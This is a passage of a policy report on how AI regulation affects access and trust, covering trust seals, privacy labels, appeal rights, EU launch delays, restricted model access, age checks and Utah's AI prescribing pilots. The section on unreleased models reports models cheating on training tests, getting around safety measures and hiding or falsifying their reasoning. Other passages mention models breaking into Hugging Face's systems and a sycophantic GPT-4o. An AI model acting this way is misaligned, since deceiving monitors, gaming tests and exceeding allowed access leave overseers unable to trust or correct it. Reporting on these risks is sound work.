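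The cause is adverse selection, which here means that the sellers with the most to hide are the keenest to buy a seal. A well-known shop hardly needs one, but a site that visitors have reason to doubt may gain many customers from it. Suppose there are 900 honest sites and 100 dishonest ones. If 10 percent of the honest sites and 30 percent of the dishonest ones apply for a seal, and the certifier approves everyone, the result looks like this:

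| | Honest sites | Dishonest sites | Share dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the seal | 90 | 30 | 25% |
| Without the seal | 810 | 70 | 8% |

To make the seal a good sign, the certifier would have to reject more than 20 of the 30 dishonest applicants. If it rejected exactly 20, one site in ten would be dishonest in both groups. A certifier that depends on applicants' fees has a reason to reject fewer. But adverse selection isn't inevitable. Edelman found that a competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and was a mildly positive sign.

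This danger applies most directly to voluntary AI labels with easy tests and to certificates that cover only a company's procedures. A chatbot company with a poor reputation may want such a label more than a trusted competitor does. The danger is much smaller for compulsory checks such as FDA clearance, because good and bad companies both have to apply.

### Labels on apps and household devices

Since December 2020, Apple has required apps in its store to display a short label listing the data they collect. Bo Bian, Xinchen Ma and Huan Tang measured the effect in *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy* by comparing the iPhone version of each app with its Android version, which had no such label at the time. After the label appeared, weekly downloads of the average iPhone app fell by 14 percent relative to the Android version. Downloads fell more for apps that collected more data and for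 those that users could easily replace.

This is much stronger evidence than a survey because it covers real downloads. But Apple was also changing its rules on tracking users around that time, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Developers fill in the labels themselves, so users may also have been reacting to inaccurate information.

The result probably carries over best to chatbots and other AI apps that people choose for themselves. Users see the label just before they download an app and can often find a similar app within seconds. A system card on a developer's website is much less likely to have this effect. The label also listed something unwelcome about most apps, whereas a seal of approval conveys only good news.

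Security labels for internet-connected devices have had a more limited test. In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (2023), Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues asked 180 people to make choices that could have real financial consequences, which gave them a reason to answer honestly. They were willing to pay significantly more for devices with better security and privacy. They most valued the removal of identifying details from data the maker stored and least valued a login that needs more than a password, mainly because it is a nuisance to use.

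Buyers of AI products might also pay for a specific benefit, such as a chatbot that doesn't keep their conversations. But the study doesn't show that they would pay for a general claim of trustworthiness, and they may not value the protections that experts consider most important. As in the earlier label experiments, participants also didn't have to notice the label themselves.

### People who can't choose the product

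A notice is useful to someone who can act on it, but a job applicant who learns that an employer uses a scoring tool can usually only accept it or give up on the job. New York City's audit summaries don't give applicants another option, even when applicants find them. The summaries also report results for groups, so a woman who reads that a tool selects men and women equally often still doesn't know whether it scored her own CV wrongly.

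A borrower has slightly more choice, because another lender may use different software. But people with poor credit records have few lenders to choose from, and those lenders may rely on similar scores. Patients have less choice. In the NHS programme, each network selected a tool and its trusts had to use it. Hospitals' plans for telling patients about the AI varied and were still unfinished when Ramsay and colleagues studied them.

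One way to give people a real choice is to let them ask for a person, rather than software, to make the decision. Human review has to be about as fast as the software, because an applicant gains nothing from a review that takes three weeks if the employer fills the job in two. Applicants also need to know that asking for it won't count against them. Even then, a person's decision isn't always fairer than the software's.

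Another way is to let people challenge the result. When a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects someone, EU data protection law gives that person the right to contest it and to have a human intervene. The word "alone" limits these rights, because a company can argue that an employee made the final decision. But in 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk systems, which should make those decisions easier to contest.

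There don't seem to be good figures on how often people use these rights against AI decisions. The nearest evidence comes from KFF, an American health research organisation, which studied private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme. In 2023, patients or their doctors appealed only 11.7 percent of the insurers' refusals to approve treatment in advance, although 81.7 percent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not the insurer used AI.

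At these rates, patients appealed about 117 of every 1,000 refusals and won 96 of those appeals. The other 883 would probably have had a lower success rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But even if only one in five would have succeeded, about 177 patients lost out by not appealing, more than the 96 who won. Rejected job applicants may be even less likely to object, since they have no doctor to help them and often don't know why they were rejected.

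Lawmakers can also protect people who never complain. Trilliant Health's *AI in Healthcare* describes a 2024 California law that bars insurers from deciding coverage with AI alone. Patients don't have to know that the insurer uses AI or ask for a human review. But they still depend on the reviewer having enough time and independence to disagree with the software.

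## How the requirements change which AI products people can get

A rule can delay a product, keep it out of some countries, limit it to certain users or prevent its release altogether. It can also let people use a product that the law would otherwise forbid.

### AI features that reached the EU late

Europeans have waited longer than Americans for several well-known AI products.

| Announced | Product | What happened in the EU | Reason the company gave |
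|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Google's chatbot Bard | Google postponed it until July 2023 | Questions from privacy regulators |
| June 2024 | Meta AI, an assistant | Meta delayed it until March 2025 | Ireland's privacy regulator objected to training on Europeans' posts |
| June 2024 | Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Apple delayed it until spring 2025 | The Digital Markets Act |
| July 2024 | Meta's models that handle images | Meta withheld them | An "unpredictable" regulatory environment |
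| September 2025 | Live translation through Apple's AirPods | Apple delayed it until December 2025 | Extra work to comply with the Digital Markets Act |
| June 2026 | Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | Apple withheld it and gave no date | The Digital Markets Act |

None of these companies gave the AI Act as its main reason. The Digital Markets Act, a competition law, makes the largest technology platforms work with competitors' products. Apple argues that the law's demands on AI assistants could endanger users' privacy and security, according to PCWPlus' Hungarian report *Az európai felhasználók még sokáig nem kapják meg az Apple nagy újítását*. Apple also says that EU regulators rejected every proposal it made for releasing Siri AI (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*).

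Apple's explanation has some support. In 2024, it offered Apple Intelligence on Macs in the EU but not on iPhones. The Digital Markets Act covers the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, whereas privacy law and the AI Act apply to both. This difference doesn't prove that Apple had no acceptable way to comply. The Digital Markets Act also can't explain every delay, since Chen (2026) reports in *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* that people in China have to wait for Siri AI too.

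### Which laws cause the delays

The best count of regional delays comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. The study covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 percent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7 percent for the UK.

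Most of the delays had little effect on access to the best models. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time. The EU had to wait once, when the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late in 2024, although European software developers could build products on it from the first day. Meta delayed or withheld about 26 percent of its releases in the EU, the highest share of any company.

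The researchers found 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets and tentatively blamed regulation for 56 of them. Data protection law was the main barrier, especially its limits on training models with personal data. Nine cases had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything.

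The AI Act has had little time to affect which AI products people can get, because the Commission could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, after the study ended. According to Figueiredo (2026), the researchers warn that enforcement could create barriers later. The study counted models, so it left out features such as Siri AI and products that small companies never tried to sell in Europe.

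Companies also have an interest in blaming regulation, because disappointed customers may press politicians to weaken it. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, reports that many European policymakers suspect American companies of slowing their launches to make a political point. The companies say they are being prudent. GovAI's researchers relied on public sources, which probably include the companies' own explanations, so their figure of 56 could be too high. But a company that withholds a product from hundreds of millions of people loses sales and gives competitors an opening, so companies have a reason not to delay launches just to make a political point.

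The difference between Britain and the EU suggests that how regulators apply a law matters as well as what it requires. Their data protection laws are broadly similar, but the researchers think EU regulators enforced theirs more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applies to language models. Delays have become less common, and the researchers found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. Clearer guidance may be part of the reason, in which case regulators can shorten some delays by answering questions sooner.

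In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026), John Lidiard, one of the study's researchers, says policymakers should take delays into account when designing AI rules. That is reasonable, but a delay caused by privacy law shouldn't be attributed to safety testing. Removing every check in the AI Act would not have brought any of the products in the table to Europe much sooner.

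### Models for selected users

In spring 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer its Claude Mythos model to the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. The newsletter *Artificial Intelligence Monitor* (asym-intel, 2026) reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic instead gave access to more than 40 organisations responsible for critical infrastructure. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

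CEPS, a think tank in Brussels, suggests that releasing dangerous capabilities to defenders before attackers get them could become normal (CEPS, 2026). People without access can still benefit. If a browser company uses the model to find and repair a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. A small hospital that runs unusual software benefits less, because perhaps nobody with access will ever examine that software.

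OpenAI has used similar "trusted access" programmes for GPT-5.5 Cyber, a security model, and GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. Both companies have since given the public most of a powerful model while withholding part of it. OpenAI, for example, withheld GPT-6 Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions.

This widens access a great deal, but some people with a good reason to want the rest still can't get it. A self-employed security researcher may find it harder to get vetted than a bank does, and the company that decides may also compete with some applicants. The safeguards also sometimes block harmless requests from ordinary users, as SecureBio found when it tested Astra on biology.

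Governments can also cut off access to models that people already use. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* reports that American export controls made Anthropic withdraw Mythos and Fable, which had been widely available. Anthropic introduced newer versions of both in November 2026. The paper suggests that American national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle to Europeans' access than European regulation.

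### Models that may never be released

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies about releasing their newest models. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. Some think researchers will solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

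The sources gave two technical reasons. Companies train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating, including by getting around safety measures. Researchers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins during training. It said it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had already delayed training one recent model to improve security.

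The report relies on anonymous sources, and "many employees" could mean a small share of the staff. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But the companies' replies didn't contradict the main claim, and Anthropic's point about internal models is a good one, since the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems had not been released either.

If the companies keep their best models to themselves, the public might see the results without being able to use the models. An Anthropic mathematician has used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Anyone can read the proof, but other mathematicians can't ask the same model about their own problems. Some people whom Mills interviewed expect companies to sell access through products for particular fields, such as science or business. That would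 protect the public from some kinds of misuse but also give a few companies a large advantage over everybody else.

### Checking every user's age

Adam's Law, California's new law on children and companion chatbots, restricts access by age. The governor signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. An operator must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that many other state laws require an operator to protect a child only once it knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a child. Companies covered by those laws therefore have an incentive not to find out users' ages.

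The protections include a procedure for users at risk of suicide, and default settings that stop the chatbot from remembering past conversations. The operator must also assess the risks to children before release and submit to audits. An operator that excludes children avoids most of these duties but still has to check users' ages and publish its method. Some companies will probably exclude teenagers to avoid the cost of protecting them.

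The law covers more than products sold as companions. It applies to chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user and meet social needs, so Eichen and Leong expect it to include some general-purpose chatbots. Customer service bots and stand-alone voice assistants are exempt.

Users of phone apps should barely notice the check. Another California law requires the phone's operating system to ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account. The chatbot app then receives a signal that places the user in one of four groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The signal doesn't include the user's name or date of birth. It can be wrong, because the person who sets up the account can enter a false age.

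On the web, the operator may not receive an age signal and would then have to check the user's age another way. Draft rules from California's attorney general would allow age estimates from a picture of the user's face, government identity documents, or cryptographic methods that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else. Asking users to tick a box that says they are 18 would not be enough. It is odd that the draft rules reject a self-reported age on a website when the law accepts an age typed into a phone.

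Age estimates from faces are often wrong by several years. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation: Age Estimation and Verification* (2024), NIST, the American standards agency, found that the best program it tested was off by 3.1 years on average on visa photos. Error rates were almost always higher for women than for men. Newer programs may do better.

The table shows what an average error of 3.1 years could mean in practice, assuming the estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true age. An operator could treat everyone who looks at least 18 as an adult, or more cautiously require users to look at least 25.

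| User | Mistake | Must look 18 | Must look 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 | Treated as an adult | 30% | 1% |
| Aged 20 | Treated as a child | 30% | 90% |
| Aged 30 | Treated as a child | 0.1% | 10% |

With the lower cut-off, nearly a third of 16-year-olds would get the adult version. The higher cut-off would stop almost all of them, but nine in ten 20-year-olds would have to prove their age in another way or accept the children's version. Most could show an identity document and give up some privacy, but an adult without one might lose access to the adult version.

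The loss of privacy can be serious, because people tell chatbots things they would not tell their friends. In 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at an outside company might have exposed pictures of identity documents that about 70,000 users had sent in to appeal decisions about their age. An operator can reduce this risk by deleting each picture at once or using one of the cryptographic methods.

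However, knowing a user's age can prevent harm. In the SAFE-Teen tests, chatbots told they were talking to a teenager crossed romantic or sexual boundaries much less often, but they got no better at detecting indirect signs of suicide risk, which adults show too. It would therefore make sense for operators to give everyone the suicide protections and require age checks only for features such as romantic role-play. Adults who only wanted help with a tax form would then not have to show their face or passport.

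### Letting AI prescribe in stages

A check can also give people access to something they could not get before. In October 2026 Nolla Health, an American start-up, began using AI in Utah to issue initial prescriptions for acne. The company says this is the first such programme that an American state regulator has authorised. Adults pay from $4.99 a month, answer questions and scan their faces with a phone. The system then chooses from a list of approved treatments, all applied to the skin. It doesn't treat severe acne.

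Physicians review the prescriptions less closely as the pilot goes on.

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Before the patient gets the prescription |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Every case, but only afterwards |
| 3 | Later patients | A sample of cases |

Sources differ on how physicians review the prescriptions. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company's blog post, describes two physicians who independently approve each early prescription, weekly reviews in the second stage, and a 10 percent monthly sample in the third. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions one physician, daily reviews and a weekly sample.

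To move to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state. It must also show that physicians agree with at least 95 percent of the AI's decisions and that no patient has had a serious adverse event. The targets are clear, but 100 patients is a small sample. If the true agreement rate were 92 percent, the system would have about an 18 percent chance of reaching 95 percent in the first 100 cases. Even if 500 patients went through the pilot without a serious adverse event, the true rate of such events could be as high as 0.6 percent, by the rule of three.

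Agreement between physicians and the AI may also be overstated, because a physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may approve a treatment that is acceptable but not the one they would have picked. The state could check for this by asking some physicians to choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice. These weaknesses are probably tolerable for mild acne, because a patient given the wrong cream can usually stop using it, but they would matter much more for heart medicine.

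Utah runs its own checks before a pilot begins. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, outside reviewers with clinical and technical experience examine the proposal, and the company provides a version of the product that officials can try to break. Nolla's contract with the office, the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), lasts 12 months and relaxes certain state rules for this product only. The company may not suggest in its advertising that the state endorses the product or use its terms of service to escape liability for harm. Patients therefore keep most of their right to sue, which gives the company a reason to be careful after the reviews become less frequent.

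Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asks whether the system is a medical device, and if so, whether it needed the FDA's permission before the pilot started.

Utah's earlier pilot shows that opening access this way can be slow. It lets a system from another company, Doctronic, renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions. Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals as they happen and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. After about three months, a licensed professional still had to authorise every request. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state by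 then, but there was also no robust evidence of benefits.

Utah's medical board wanted the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), officials pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That is a fair answer for the first stage, but not for the later ones, when physicians no longer review every refill. By then the state should have better evidence than a test on old records could have provided, because the patients are real and the physicians' corrections are on file.

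### What compliance costs small companies

A requirement can also reduce choice by driving companies out of the market or discouraging them from entering it. The European Commission's estimate of less than €15,000 for a typical high-risk system leaves out the largest cost for many newcomers, which is setting up a quality management system. In a 2021 study for the Commission, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, Renda and colleagues estimated that setting one up from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

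For a company with €1 million in yearly turnover, setting up the quality management system would cost 19 to 33 percent of turnover. At €10 million the share would be about 2 to 3 percent, and at €1 billion it would hardly matter. These figures are probably too high for some small companies, because the AI Act now allows them simpler procedures and makers of medical devices already have such a system. They may be too low for others, since nobody knew in 2021 what the standards would require.

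Small companies say regulation is already slowing them down. In a survey of start-ups and small technology companies in the EU and Britain by ACT, a trade association for app developers, six in ten reported delayed access to frontier models, and nearly 60 percent of developers reported delays in launching their products. More than a third had removed or weakened features to comply with rules. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* reports that 60 percent of European developers, in what appears to be the same survey, said they had made no such changes.

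ACT campaigns for its members, so it has an interest in reporting a high number. Its finding on delayed access and GovAI's finding that only 11 percent of models came late to the EU could both be right, because a single delayed model can affect thousands of companies. The survey can't show how many of the removed features would have harmed users.

Evidence from the EU's data protection law (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, suggests that regulation can drive products away. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of the market, they estimated that both app use and the benefit to users would be about a third lower in the long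 run.

The AI Act probably won't have an effect on that scale. The data protection law applied to almost every app that handled personal data, old or new, including free ones that hobbyists had stopped maintaining. The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to a short list of uses, and most systems already on sale can stay on sale unchanged. A company that sells hiring software to large employers also has more money to spend on compliance than someone who gives away a torch app. The fall in new apps is the more worrying part of the result, because people don't complain about missing products they never knew were possible.

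The study measured consumers' loss of choice but not their gains in privacy. Some of the apps that left may have collected data without a good reason.

### Harm avoided and buyers who want checks

Whether a delay is worth it depends on how likely the check is to find a serious fault. Suppose a diagnostic tool would save five lives a month, and an official check takes six months. During the delay, 30 people die whom the tool would have saved. If there is a one-in-20 chance that the check catches a fault that would have killed 1,000 people, it saves 50 lives on average, so the delay is worth it. At a one-in-50 chance, it saves only 20, and the delay does more harm than good. Nobody has good figures for how much harm is caused by delaying AI products or prevented by checking them, which is partly why people disagree so much about the rules.

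Early access can also be worth less than it seems. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) describes how large companies rushed generative AI into their products and then had to pull some features within days. Someone who had to wait for one of these features lost very little. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was available for less than a week, and users would have been better off without it.

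Some buyers only consider products that have passed a safety check. Suppliers had to show that they met the official rules before they could compete for the NHS contracts for chest diagnostics. For a small supplier, passing those checks may be the only way to get a hospital to consider it alongside a famous brand. If governments dropped the checks, each hospital would have to examine every bidder's safety itself, and many would probably save time by buying from a company they already knew. But most American hospitals didn't wait for an official check before adopting AI that drafts doctors' notes, so buyers don't always require one.
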